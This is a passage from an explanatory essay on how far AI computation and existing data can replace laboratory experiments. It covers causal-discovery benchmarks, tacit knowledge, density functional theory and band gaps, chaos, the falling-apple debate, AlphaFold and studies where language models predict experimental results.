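These counts are for the worst case, and a typical network may need fewer experiments. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) considers experiments that each set one randomly chosen variable, and allows for hidden common causes. In densely connected random networks, the expected share of causal arrows that a researcher would get backwards shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but in sparse networks it may not. Clever design can therefore save many experiments, provided that researchers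 can set the variables, which is possible when biologists suppress many genes at once but not when the variable is a patient's age.

### Learning to experiment from a library

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that a system trained only by imitation can learn to run experiments and use the results. Pearl has argued that a machine which only fits patterns in observed data stays at the level of association, however good the fit, which would seem to rule out such learning, including by systems trained on text. The researchers recorded an expert program working on small networks of five variables, A to E. The program set each variable in turn, noted what changed, and then used what it had found to push a chosen variable as high as possible. A second system learned only by imitating these recordings, and in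 none of them did D influence E. The researchers then let it act on new networks in which D was the main influence on E. It ran the experiments, found the link and used it, scoring close to the best possible.

Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, also played a game described in words. Either colour, shape or texture secretly determined which object earned a reward, and the model could alter objects to find out which property mattered. After four worked examples, it could handle a property that had never determined the reward in those examples, but only if they included explanations or written-out reasoning.

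In these tests the systems learned a method for finding out how a network or game works, but they still had to intervene in each new one to learn how it worked. Lampinen and colleagues also point out that the results of an experiment are still interventional when someone else reads them. Pearl's objection holds for a system that has only observed the world, but it is weaker against a language model, because its training text includes many reports of experiments.

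More recent tests show how well current commercial models experiment. They cannot show what models learn from text alone, because developers also train these models by scoring their attempts at tasks. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) tests how well models map hidden networks using a limited number of interventions. A standard algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions scored 42.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%. GPT-5.4's score was slightly worse than that of a randomly drawn network. Deb and colleagues present these figures mainly as a check on their test, which they are still calibrating.

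Newer models do better, but unevenly. In *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a model gets 15 experiments and about 25 controls to find out why a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse, has begun to fail, and to recommend a repair. GPT-6 Astra gave an acceptable repair and explanation in 43% of cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Yet Opus answered 98% of questions correctly in a companion test that spelled out what to compare, so the hard part was deciding what to try. When a repair needed fixes for two separate causes, even Astra found it only 6% of the time. The task is harder than real science in one respect, because Chen and colleagues assigned the causal roles at random, which made knowledge of real greenhouses a poor guide.

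Liu and colleagues traced the mistakes of 13 models in a similar test and found that 94.5% came from gathering the wrong evidence or too little of it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases when it was given well-controlled experiments, but it rarely held the other variables fixed when it designed its own. GPT-6 Astra did so without being told to, and got every case right on one fixed set of problems. Three models that never ran controlled experiments began to do so when the prompt included a five-step procedure, though they still made more mistakes than Astra. Models therefore seem able to learn how to experiment, partly even from a page of instructions.

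### What nobody wrote down

Published work leaves out much of what laboratory workers know. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, give examples from the search for solid materials to replace the liquid in batteries. Workers in the field know which published recipes tend to produce unwanted by-products, and which impressive measurements reflect the shape of the sample more than the material. Several groups may have tried a family of materials and dropped it without publishing anything. Some of this is *tacit knowledge*, skill that practitioners have not written down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi held that people cannot fully put such skill into words. For example, an experienced researcher can see that a curve has the wrong shape without being able to say exactly how.

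Bisht and colleagues conclude that training on more published papers will not fill these gaps. That seems right, but unpublished failures are much easier to recover than tacit skill. They cite a 2016 project that trained a model on failed attempts to make a class of crystals. The failures were already in unpublished records and only had to be collected. The trained model chose conditions for new compounds better than experienced chemists did. The tacit skill Polanyi described may never be written down, but apprentices acquire it by practising, and perhaps a machine with hands and sensors could too.

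*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could make up for a lack of laboratory experience. In the study, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks without human guidance. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025. About 5% of the people with models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. However, the people with models tended to get somewhat further through the intermediate steps.

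Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, as one would expect if much of the difficulty lay in things easier to show than to describe. But the models also gave some plainly wrong advice, so missing tacit knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. Far stronger models have come out since, and the trial does not show how much they would help.

Written knowledge can also be wrong, and correcting it may require a measurement. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. Bisht and colleagues suspect that a model trained on the literature of the time would have dismissed the pattern as an error. Many of Shechtman's colleagues did dismiss it, and he received the Nobel Prize for the discovery 29 years later.

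### Does Gödel's theorem make experiments necessary?

Duraisamy makes a much broader claim, that Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Stephen Wolfram's idea of *computational irreducibility* together "guarantee" that no purely computational system can discover every truth about nature.

Kurt Gödel published his incompleteness theorems in 1931. The first, in Barkley Rosser's later version, is that if a computer could list a set of axioms, and the axioms are strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and never lead to a contradiction, then some statement about whole numbers can be neither proved nor disproved from them. Gödel's example was a statement constructed to be true exactly when it has no proof from the axioms. A proof of it would lead to a contradiction, so it has no proof and is therefore true.

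Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no fixed set of axioms yields all the truths of arithmetic, so a physical theory that contains enough arithmetic will have mathematical consequences that its axioms cannot prove. But physical measurements can't settle a statement about whole numbers either. To decide such a statement, mathematicians have to adopt a new axiom and argue for it, and an AI system could do the same.

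Incompleteness doesn't explain why other questions need experiments either. The list of possible passwords is finite, and Gödel's theorem has no bearing on it. Alfred Tarski showed that elementary Euclidean geometry is complete, meaning that every statement in its language can be proved or disproved from its axioms. But nobody can deduce from those axioms how high a mountain is or whether real space obeys them. Measurements have shown that space near the sun deviates slightly from them.

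Duraisamy's better argument, made in passing, is that experiments supply information that deduction cannot reach. This argument does not depend on Gödel, and it applies to both the cat's name and the wires in the sealed machine.

Computational irreducibility is the idea that some processes can only be predicted by working through every step. A computer that has the rules and the starting state can do this without measuring anything further, so the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

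## If the laws are known, can computation replace measurement?

Predicting something from a known law can take little computation. A laptop can use the law of gravity and the present positions of the sun, earth and moon to calculate in seconds the date of an eclipse two centuries from now. The electrons in a crystal of table salt also obey a known law, an equation that Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926, but no computer could store its exact solution. Chemists and engineers need solutions to the equation to predict how a substance will behave.

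### The band gap of a crystal

In many crystals there is a range of energies that no electron can have, and the width of this range is the *band gap*. Physicists measure it in electronvolts (eV), where one electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when a one-volt battery pushes it. The gap determines which part of sunlight a solar cell absorbs and what colour an LED shines. A gap of about 1.9 eV gives red light, and one of about 2.7 eV gives blue.

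In principle the gap follows from Schrödinger's equation, but the equation is hard to solve because electrons repel one another, so where one is likely to be depends on where all the others are. The solution, called the *wavefunction*, has to give a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons. Suppose a physicist divides space into a grid with ten points in each direction, or 1,000 points in all. One electron then requires 1,000 numbers, two require a million, and N require 1,000ᴺ, so each added electron takes a thousand times as much memory. A sodium atom and a chlorine atom together have 28 electrons, which makes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Electrons are interchangeable, which shortens the list, but it still grows exponentially with the number of electrons.

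Cleverer methods get further by leaving out arrangements that hardly matter. The Vanguard USA's *Chinese Team Wins 2026 ACM Gordon Bell Prize* (2026) reports that a Chinese team won the supercomputing award in November 2026 for a calculation on the cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur atoms that helps bacteria turn nitrogen into ammonia. Physicists had often described simulating this cluster as a job for future quantum computers. Even with 20,480 nodes of the world's fastest supercomputer, the team treated only a chosen set of the cluster's electrons in full.

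### Trading accuracy for time

Most physicists avoid the wavefunction altogether. *Density functional theory* (DFT) instead uses the electron density, which is the average number of electrons per unit volume at each point in space. Storing the density on the grid above takes 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. The program starts with a guessed density, calculates the average force on each electron, solves a separate equation for each one, and combines the results to get a new density. It repeats this until the density stops changing.

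The method would give the exact total energy if physicists knew one ingredient, the *exchange-correlation functional*, which accounts for the ways electrons avoid one another. Nobody knows it, so users have to choose among hundreds of approximations, as Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*. The simplest, LDA, treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform cloud and underestimates band gaps by about half.

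The *GW method* starts from a DFT result and calculates the energy needed to add or remove one electron, including how the other electrons shift in response. This is closer to what the band gap is, but the calculation takes longer. Computing time grows roughly as N³ for DFT and N⁴ for GW, where N is the size of the system.

Suppose a crystal with 100 electrons takes one minute with DFT and 100 minutes with GW. With 1,000 electrons, DFT takes 17 hours and GW about two years. With 10,000, DFT takes about two years and GW 19,000 years. A cube of silicon with 10,000 outer electrons would still be less than four nanometres across. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster could handle ten times as many electrons with DFT, but fewer than six times as many with GW.

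*A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps* (Carvalho, Marif and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 132 materials with measured bandgaps. PBE and HSE06 are two widely used versions of DFT.

| Method | Cost relative to PBE | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| PBE | 1 | 1.13 eV |
| HSE06 | 100 to 1,000 | 0.46 eV |
| GW | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.28 eV |
| PBE with a learned correction | about 1 | 0.41 eV |

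A simple solar cell works best with a band gap between about 1.0 and 1.5 eV, so an error of 1.13 eV makes the calculation that takes the least compute nearly useless for choosing a material. Even GW has an error of more than half the width of that range.

The GW figures come from *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025). The study used several million processor-hours and limited its more demanding GW calculations to crystals with at most six atoms in the repeating unit. The most elaborate version gave a result for only 101 of 171 crystals, because the others needed too much memory or time. That version's average error was still about 0.3 eV.

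Some of its successes were partly luck. For diamond it gave a gap of 5.64 eV, close to the measured 5.5 eV. But the calculation ignores atomic vibrations, which lower diamond's gap by about 0.4 eV, and another error happened to cancel most of this one. In a material where the errors don't cancel, the same method can be quite inaccurate, and a user with no measurement to compare with would not know.

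Calculations can also expose bad measurements. For beryllium selenide, Großmann and colleagues calculated a gap of 3.98 eV, while their reference data gave 5.5 eV. They found that the older experiment behind the 5.5 eV figure had probably measured a different, larger energy difference in the same crystal. The calculation gave them reason to doubt that measurement, but they needed a newer experiment, which had put the gap at about 3.8 eV, to confirm the suspicion.

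All these methods describe an ideal crystal, and a real sample may differ from it. Großmann and colleagues found no band gap in copper sulphide with its atoms in perfectly ordered positions, but real samples have one of about 1.1 to 1.2 eV, probably in part because their atoms deviate from those positions. Impurities matter even more for some properties. Replacing one silicon atom in a million with phosphorus raises silicon's electrical conductivity roughly a millionfold, and an engineer cannot work out from equations how much phosphorus a particular wafer contains.

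### Learning a better approximation

PBE's errors are fairly regular, so a neural network can learn to correct them. Carvalho and colleagues trained one on 752 materials with measured gaps to predict the error from a material's composition and structure. The last row of the table shows the result. More than a quarter of the 132 materials were in the network's training data. On the others, its average error was 0.48 eV, still less than half that of uncorrected PBE.

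The correction depends on the quality of the measurements behind it. Where Carvalho and colleagues had several published values for one material, the highest and lowest typically differed by 0.20 eV. They also trained a network on nearly five times as many materials, with less reliable data. It accounted for 26% of the variation in DFT's errors, compared with 49% for the original, though its test data were noisier too. Here computation has extended the benefit of old experiments to new materials more than it has replaced experiments. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, also learned from measured examples.

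Luise and colleagues, at Microsoft, trained a network called Skala mainly on the results of other calculations. They produced most of its roughly 400,000 training examples with very accurate methods that are slow but practical for small molecules. Skala serves as the exchange-correlation functional in ordinary DFT. On GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 sets of chemistry problems, its weighted average energy error is 2.8 kilocalories per mole. The most accurate established functional in their comparison has an error of 3.2 and takes more computation to run.

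Chemists want errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole. An error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier changes the reaction's predicted speed at room temperature about fivefold. Skala's error was 0.92 kilocalories per mole when it predicted the energy needed to pull small molecules apart into atoms, but only for the kinds of molecule its training data covered. This improvement came from reasoning alone, by working out more consequences of a known law.

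Skala cannot yet handle crystals. *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces* (Abdallah, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a functional that can, trained on only 2,670 examples. Experiments show that a carbon monoxide molecule on a platinum surface sits directly on top of an atom, but in a well-known error, common functionals put it in the hollow between three atoms. The new functional gets the position right, even when trained without any data on solid platinum. It does less well on oxides. It predicts that forming nickel oxide releases about 1.5 eV of energy, while the measured value is about 2.5 eV. This may be because the training data contained no insulators or semiconductors.

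A simulator that follows moving atoms must recalculate the forces on them thousands or millions of times. A learned *interatomic potential* speeds this up by predicting the forces directly from the atoms' positions, without calculating the electrons. In *UMA*, Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a family of such models on about 500 million structures with DFT results. These models cut a calculation from hours to less than a second. For unfamiliar inorganic materials, the models' predicted energies differ from DFT's by 0.017 to 0.020 eV per atom, at the upper end of what the team considers accurate enough for practical use. For gases held in a type of porous crystal, the error is about three times the practical target.

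Those tests compare UMA with DFT, which has errors of its own. *UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) compared learned potentials with measurements of about 1,500 minerals. Two of the six models in the main test failed in more than 85% of simulations. UMA, which the team also tested, completed every simulation, but its average error in density was 5.3%, above the roughly 2 to 3% that engineers can accept. Its predictions of how strongly minerals resist shearing were off by 77% on average.

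So far, machine learning has done more to overcome the limit on size than the limit on accuracy. The US Department of Energy reports that another learned method, MALA, has handled more than 100,000 atoms and is over 5,000 times faster than DFT for 2,000 atoms. But a model trained to match DFT will generally reproduce DFT's mistakes. Nobody has proved that a method for ordinary materials can't be both fast and accurate, and so many assumed limits on algorithms were overcome in 2026 that it would be rash to rule one out.

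### Five unsolved problems

In November 2026 Discovered Materials, a San Francisco start-up, offered $1 million in prizes for solutions to five problems in materials science. One is to improve DFT. Clubic's *Une start-up promet un million de dollars pour résoudre cinq problèmes scientifiques* lists the others:

- explain why copper-based materials called cuprates conduct electricity without resistance when cold
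- predict the structure of the boundary between silicon and silicon dioxide, which nearly all chips contain
- predict how the small grains inside a material affect the way it conducts heat
- explain why light changes the behaviour of some materials, including whether they superconduct

The cuprates carry the largest prize, $400,000, according to Hindustan Times' *IIT Madras alumni-founded AI startup offers up to $1 million*. Physicists discovered superconductivity in these materials by experiment in 1986. They already knew the equation for the electrons, but they still don't agree on an explanation.

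Before announcing the prizes, the company gave AI agents internet access and several days to work on each problem. Fernholz reports in *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems* that they made little headway. That was a short trial compared with the roughly six weeks Alpöge and Claude needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The agents also lacked an advantage they have in mathematics, where Lean can check a proof. Advaith Sridhar, a co-founder of the company, told Fernholz that problems in materials science are harder to state clearly because they seldom have a yes-or-no answer. A theory of cuprates, for example, has to agree with measurements, including ones that nobody has made yet.

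### Chaos

Even a fast and exact method of calculation can make bad predictions if its starting data are slightly wrong. In a *chaotic* system, small errors grow exponentially, so how far ahead anyone can predict is given by

useful time = doubling time × log₂(tolerable error / starting error).

Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once its temperatures are off by 10 degrees. If the starting measurements are accurate to 0.1 degree, the error has to grow a hundredfold, which takes 6.6 doublings, or about 13 days. Thermometers ten times as accurate would add less than a week, and even a millionfold improvement would extend the forecast to only 53 days. In the real atmosphere, small errors grow faster than large ones, so better thermometers would help even less.

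Chaos therefore prevents even the most intelligent forecaster from predicting today whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon next year. The forecaster can still predict that July there will be warmer than January, because averages can be predictable even when details are not. Similarly, the molecules in a tyre collide chaotically, but a mechanic can calculate the pressure from the temperature, the volume and the amount of air. The orbits of the planets are also chaotic, but errors in predicting them take millions of years to become serious, so astronomers can still predict eclipses. Where errors grow quickly, new measurements help correct them, which is why weather services keep taking them.

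### Computational irreducibility

A process can be hard to predict even when its starting state is known exactly. For example, rule 30 generates rows of black and white cells, each from the row above. If the cells directly above and to the upper right of a new cell are both white, the new cell copies the colour of the cell to its upper left. Otherwise, it takes the opposite colour. Starting from a single black cell, the rule produces a pattern whose middle column looks random. The direct way to find the millionth row is to compute all the rows before it.

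Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that in many systems, including natural ones, there is no general way to find the outcome without working through each step. He regards every natural process as a computation, and holds that people and AI systems cannot perform a more sophisticated kind of computation than the process itself. He proposes this as a principle, and nobody has proved that it holds throughout nature. He also trained a neural network on 32 million examples of patterns produced by a rule whose steps cannot in general be skipped. It continued the simple parts correctly but got the complicated parts only roughly right. The network was small, with about 800,000 adjustable numbers, so its failure is weak evidence about larger systems.

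If Wolfram is right, no AI system will find a shortcut for every process. But a computer may still go through the steps much faster than nature does. Wolfram also holds that every irreducible system has infinitely many "pockets" that can be predicted with less work. The gliders in the Game of Life are an example.

When a system's behavior can only be worked out step by step, an experiment may be the quickest way to carry out those steps. A crystal large enough to see contains more electrons than any computer could track. Researchers can measure its energy gap by shining light on it, but only after someone has made the crystal.

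### When a rough answer is enough

Engineers can usually test a few candidates to find one that works, so they seldom need an exact prediction. A rough calculation is useful if it tells them which candidates to try.

Carvalho and colleagues looked at 73 materials whose measured gaps suit a solar cell, and their corrected calculation put only 31 of them (42%) in the right range. A calculation that misses more than half of the suitable materials can still help an engineer choose which ones to make. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates are suitable, and the calculation keeps 42% of those and, say, 5% of the rest. That leaves 537 candidates, of which 42 are suitable, so about one in 13 is worth making, up from one in 100. The engineer loses 58 suitable materials, but that hardly matters if only one is needed. A slower, more accurate method could then narrow down the 537 before any laboratory work.

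Calculation can also supply details that are hard to measure, such as the path a stray atom takes through a chip. Physicists first check their simulator against properties they can measure, then use it to calculate the ones they can't.

Rough screening works less well when a material has to meet many requirements. If a calculation has an 80% chance of being right about each of five properties, and the errors are independent, only about a third of the materials that pass all five calculations will have all five properties. Luise and colleagues say that computer screening often sends too many candidates to the laboratory, and that many of them fail there. The time each remaining test takes also matters. Thirteen tests run one after another take three months if each takes a week, but thirteen years if each takes a year.

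Somebody also has to be able to make the material. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, seven AI models searched for electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which would help to cool stacked chips. The models averaged between 1.3 and 4 new materials per run that passed the computational tests. Only one of the materials, from GPT-5.6 Sol, had a plausible recipe. The company is now trying to make the materials in its laboratory.

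## How far can existing data stand in for a new experiment?

Researchers save much of the time it takes to make and measure a new material when someone has already recorded the measurement they need. Physicists studying gravity once had such a measurement. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's oval orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's law predicted, even with the pull of the other planets included. Astronomers later put the excess at about 43 arcseconds per century, just over a hundredth of a degree. They searched for an unseen planet to explain it and found none. In November 1915 Albert Einstein calculated the same figure from general relativity, his new theory of gravity, without adjusting anything to fit.

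Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, use this case in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they argue that careful thinkers could tell Einstein was right before British astronomers used the eclipse of May 1919 to confirm that the sun's gravity bends starlight as he had predicted. They think people insist on new observations because people tend to adjust theories to fit results they already know, and that a reasoner without this weakness could give the old data full weight as evidence.

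In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso tested an earlier version of general relativity against Mercury's orbit and got only 18 arcseconds. But Einstein couldn't use old records to check his prediction about starlight. The astronomer Erwin Freundlich looked through existing photographs of eclipses and found them unsuitable, because nobody had taken them for that purpose. Einstein's prediction at the time, from 1911, was about half the correct value. A better reasoner might have avoided this mistake, but astronomers needed new photographs to expose it.

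### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky had made a bolder claim in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit per second, and after a month and a half they have sent a grid of 4,194,304 bits. Another grid arrives ten years later, and then another. By the third grid, physicists have largely worked out the laws of the universe that the grids depict, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

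Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the evidence available to him. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

The story also gives the theoretical limit, which is that one bit of data can, on average, eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Twenty perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions can therefore single out one possibility in about a million, and four million could single out one in 2 to the power of four million. The basic laws of physics fit on a few pages, so a single video frame has more than enough bits to specify them. But Yudkowsky adds that a bit provides no information about a quantity it is uncorrelated with, and his critics build on this condition.

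The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), argues that video frames of a falling apple would fit far too many laws. Three frames give three heights, just enough to calculate one acceleration. A fourth frame can show whether the acceleration is constant, but the two-thousandth adds almost nothing. A constant acceleration has many possible explanations. The ground might push or pull on everything equally, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. To explain it by Newton's law of gravitation, the observer has to suppose that an object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple lies outside the picture.

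A second apple would make Newton's law seem less plausible, because the two apples would fall side by side without visibly approaching each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart do attract each other, but in ten seconds each would move little more than a billionth of a metre. A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder than that attraction. Henry Cavendish measured a pull of this kind in the 1790s, but he used heavy lead balls, a delicate hanging rod and an enclosure to keep out draughts, and, as titotal says, nobody films such an experiment by accident.

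Probability theory shows why a better reasoner would have the same difficulty. When someone compares two theories in the light of new data,

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the data under theory 1 / probability of the data under theory 2).

Newton's law and general relativity predict the same webcam video to within a tiny fraction of a pixel. The likelihood ratio is therefore almost exactly 1, and the video barely changes the odds between the two theories. Their predictions for the precession of Mercury's orbit differ by 43 arcseconds per century, which telescopes could measure. Newton's law could still explain the extra precession if an unseen planet were pulling on Mercury, so the failed searches for such a planet were also evidence for general relativity.

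Yudkowsky's wording is easier to defend than the popular version of his claim. Einstein began his work on general relativity by noticing that a person in a closed room cannot tell gravity from acceleration, and titotal's spaceship example makes the same point. A powerful reasoner might well list general relativity among its hypotheses after three frames, but it would have no good reason to believe the theory. The apple and the grass in titotal's illustrations were computer animations, and their programmers had included neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity.

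The two agree on more than their examples suggest. According to titotal, an AI system with humanity's experimental results could have found the laws of physics far faster than people did. They disagree mainly about how often existing data include the decisive measurement.

### Connections that nobody had made

Sometimes the evidence is already published but scattered across separate papers. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, compared papers about fish oil with papers about Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which fingers turn white and numb in the cold. Some researchers had found that fish oil makes blood flow more easily and platelets less likely to clump. Others had found that many Raynaud's patients have thick blood and platelets that clump readily. The two groups did not cite each other. Swanson combined their findings and proposed that fish oil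 might help Raynaud's patients.

Three years later, doctors tested the idea in a controlled trial with 32 people. Fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not in those whose attacks came from another disease. Swanson had formed a good hypothesis from reading, but it took a trial to find out which patients it applied to.

In *literature-based discovery*, researchers combine papers reporting that A affects B with separate papers reporting that B affects C, and infer that A may affect C. Such chains are easy to find but often misleading, because A's effect on B may be too weak to matter, or something else may cancel it. In 1988 Swanson used eleven such links to connect magnesium deficiency with migraine. Later trials of magnesium as a treatment had conflicting results.

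AI systems can read far more papers than Swanson could. A team at the University of New Hampshire used one to extract experimental details from decades of articles on magnets. Sputnik Türkiye's *Yapay zeka daha önce bilinmeyen 25 manyetik malzemeyi tanımladı* (2026) reports that the resulting database lists 67,573 magnetic materials, including 25 compounds that nobody had previously recognised as staying magnetic at high temperatures.

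### A compound from 1999

In October 2026, Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, announced a find of the same kind. Its *Two Room-Temperature Antiferromagnetic Semiconductor Candidates* (2026) describes a search by a team of AI agents running on Claude Opus 5.5. The search involved more than 90 agents and took three days, according to iXBT's Russian-language report *90+ агентов Claude Opus 5.5 за три дня помогли найти два магнитных*.

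The agents were looking for an unusual magnet. In a fridge magnet, the atoms act like small magnets that all point the same way. This arrangement also sorts the electrons by *spin*, a property that can be up or down, and engineers use the sorting to store and read data. But the magnet's field disturbs nearby components. In an *antiferromagnet*, neighbouring atoms point in opposite directions and their fields cancel, but ordinary antiferromagnets do not sort electrons by energy and spin. An antiferromagnet can do so if the atoms pointing up and the atoms pointing down are different elements or have different surroundings. Physicists call such a material *Luttinger compensated*.

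*Luttinger compensated bipolarized magnetic semiconductor* (2025) predicted the first two semiconductors of this type. They would be useless in a phone because their magnetic order disappears at −63 °C and −198 °C, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Semi-conducteurs magnétiques* (2026). Vals AI wanted one that works at room temperature.

The agents designed one candidate from scratch, an oxide of yttrium, barium, manganese and iron with a predicted band gap of 2.35 eV. Its manganese and iron atoms have to alternate like the squares of a chessboard, but this pattern breaks down at about 680 °C (950 K). Chemists normally make such oxides at 900 to 1,300 °C, so the usual methods would leave these atoms disordered.

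The agents' other candidate already existed. Chemists first made KV[Cr(CN)₆], a relative of the pigment Prussian blue, in 1999. They chose vanadium and chromium so that the magnetism of one would cancel that of the other. Researchers who studied the compound under pressure had even noted its spin sorting in 2008, but they did not pursue it. Nobody had identified it as a semiconductor of the kind that Vals AI was looking for. The evidence on it is a mixture of old measurements and new calculations:

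| Property of KV[Cr(CN)₆] | Calculated | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Stays magnetically ordered up to 376 K (103 °C) | | Yes, in the 1999 powder |
| Net magnetism | Zero in a perfect dry crystal | 0.125 Bohr magnetons per unit in the powder |
| Band gap | Yes | No |
| Range of energies in which all electrons have the same spin | Yes | No |

A Bohr magneton is roughly the magnetism of one electron's spin, so the powder's magnetism almost cancelled out. The powder also had water in its pores, and the two versions of density functional theory the agents used give different predictions of its effect. The more accurate version predicts that the spin sorting survives, while the faster one predicts that water shrinks one of the two useful energy ranges by more than half.

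The old measurement was valuable because it settled the point on which the 2025 candidates had failed. Nobody had reason to investigate the other properties in 1999, because physicists had not yet predicted semiconductors of this type. The agents have saved chemists the search for a candidate, and perhaps the work of inventing a recipe, but somebody still has to make the compound again and measure its spin sorting.

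### What AlphaFold learned from fifty years of measurements

Researchers can also use old data to answer questions about things nobody has measured, provided those things resemble ones that have been measured. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists have traditionally found this shape by growing crystals of the protein and scattering X-rays from them, which is slow. In 1971 they began to collect the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on roughly 170,000 of these structures.

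AlphaFold also drew evidence about evolution from millions of protein sequences that biologists had collected for other reasons. If two distant positions in a chain tend to change together across related species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one has to fit the change at the other. AlphaFold learned to combine such clues with the patterns in the measured shapes.

AlphaFold's main test, in 2020, guarded well against memorised answers. The organisers of CASP, a regular competition in protein prediction, gave entrants the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories had not yet published. AlphaFold's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. DeepMind has since released more than 200 million predicted structures, over a thousand for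 every structure AlphaFold trained on.

Newer programs for predicting molecular structure are less accurate when few similar structures have been measured. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to small molecules, which drug designers need to know. In *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (2025), Škrinjar and colleagues tested it and similar programs on 2,600 bound pairs that laboratories released after the programs' training data ended. Accuracy fell steadily as the pairs became less like the training examples, because the programs had largely memorised how familiar molecules bind. RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, has far fewer measured structures than proteins, and entrants in the 2024 CASP competition predicted RNA shapes poorly unless somebody had already measured a similar one.

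Many fields have no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank. Smit and Garcia (2026) argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that materials science has too little data, and making materials is too complicated, for the approach that worked with text and images. Prashant Singh of Ames National Laboratory told AZoM (*Securing America's Critical Mineral Supply Through Physics-Informed AI*) that a model trained only on data predicts only within the range of that data. He hopes to get beyond that range by building known physics into the model. This should help where the physics is known and quick to calculate.

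### Predicting results in advance

If an AI system could reliably predict the result of an experiment, the experiment would be unnecessary. Researchers can measure how close language models come to this by testing them on past experiments, but the results may have been in the models' training data. This problem, called *leakage*, can let a model score well even if it can't predict results it hasn't seen.

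*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), by the neuroscientists Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues, describes a test called BrainBench. Experts rewrote 200 summaries of neuroscience papers from 2023 so that each gave a different but plausible result. For example, a finding that a drug improved memory might become a finding that it made memory worse. Language models and human experts then had to pick the real summary from each pair. The models chose correctly 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for the 171 human experts and 50% for guessing.

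To check whether the models had memorised the summaries, Love's team compared how well each model predicted the text with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A model predicts memorised text unusually well, and this sign appeared for famous speeches but not for the summaries. The models also did much worse when they saw only the altered passages without the background and methods, so they were using the description of the experiment. In a follow-up, a model with only 124 million parameters matched the experts after training on neuroscience papers alone. That suggests that many results in a field follow patterns an experienced reader could learn. But choosing between two stated results is easier than predicting one without being given options, and the real result was always one that scientists had thought worth publishing.

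Social scientists have asked models to predict the size of an effect as well as its direction. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with more than 100,000 American participants. In a typical experiment, some people read a persuasive message, others do not, and everyone then answers the same question. The team asked GPT-4 to answer as many different imaginary Americans in each group, and used the difference between the groups' average answers as its prediction. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 measured effects, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. GPT-4 did at least as well as the study's human forecasters.

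Some of the experiments were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so their results could not have been in it. The correlation for those experiments was 0.90, which makes leakage an unlikely explanation. But correlation does not depend on scale. If three messages change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points, predictions of 2, 4 and 6 correlate with them perfectly, and GPT-4 did tend to overestimate effects. Its predictions were also much less accurate for very large studies that compare many treatments for the same outcome. A campaign could use GPT-4 to decide which messages to test, but its predictions would not be a reliable guide to how many votes those messages would win.

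### Genes and a very simple rival

The human genome has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form some 200 million pairs, far too many for biologists to alter every pair and observe the effect. Several teams have therefore trained large neural networks on measurements from millions of cells, hoping to predict the effects instead. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested these networks in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025).

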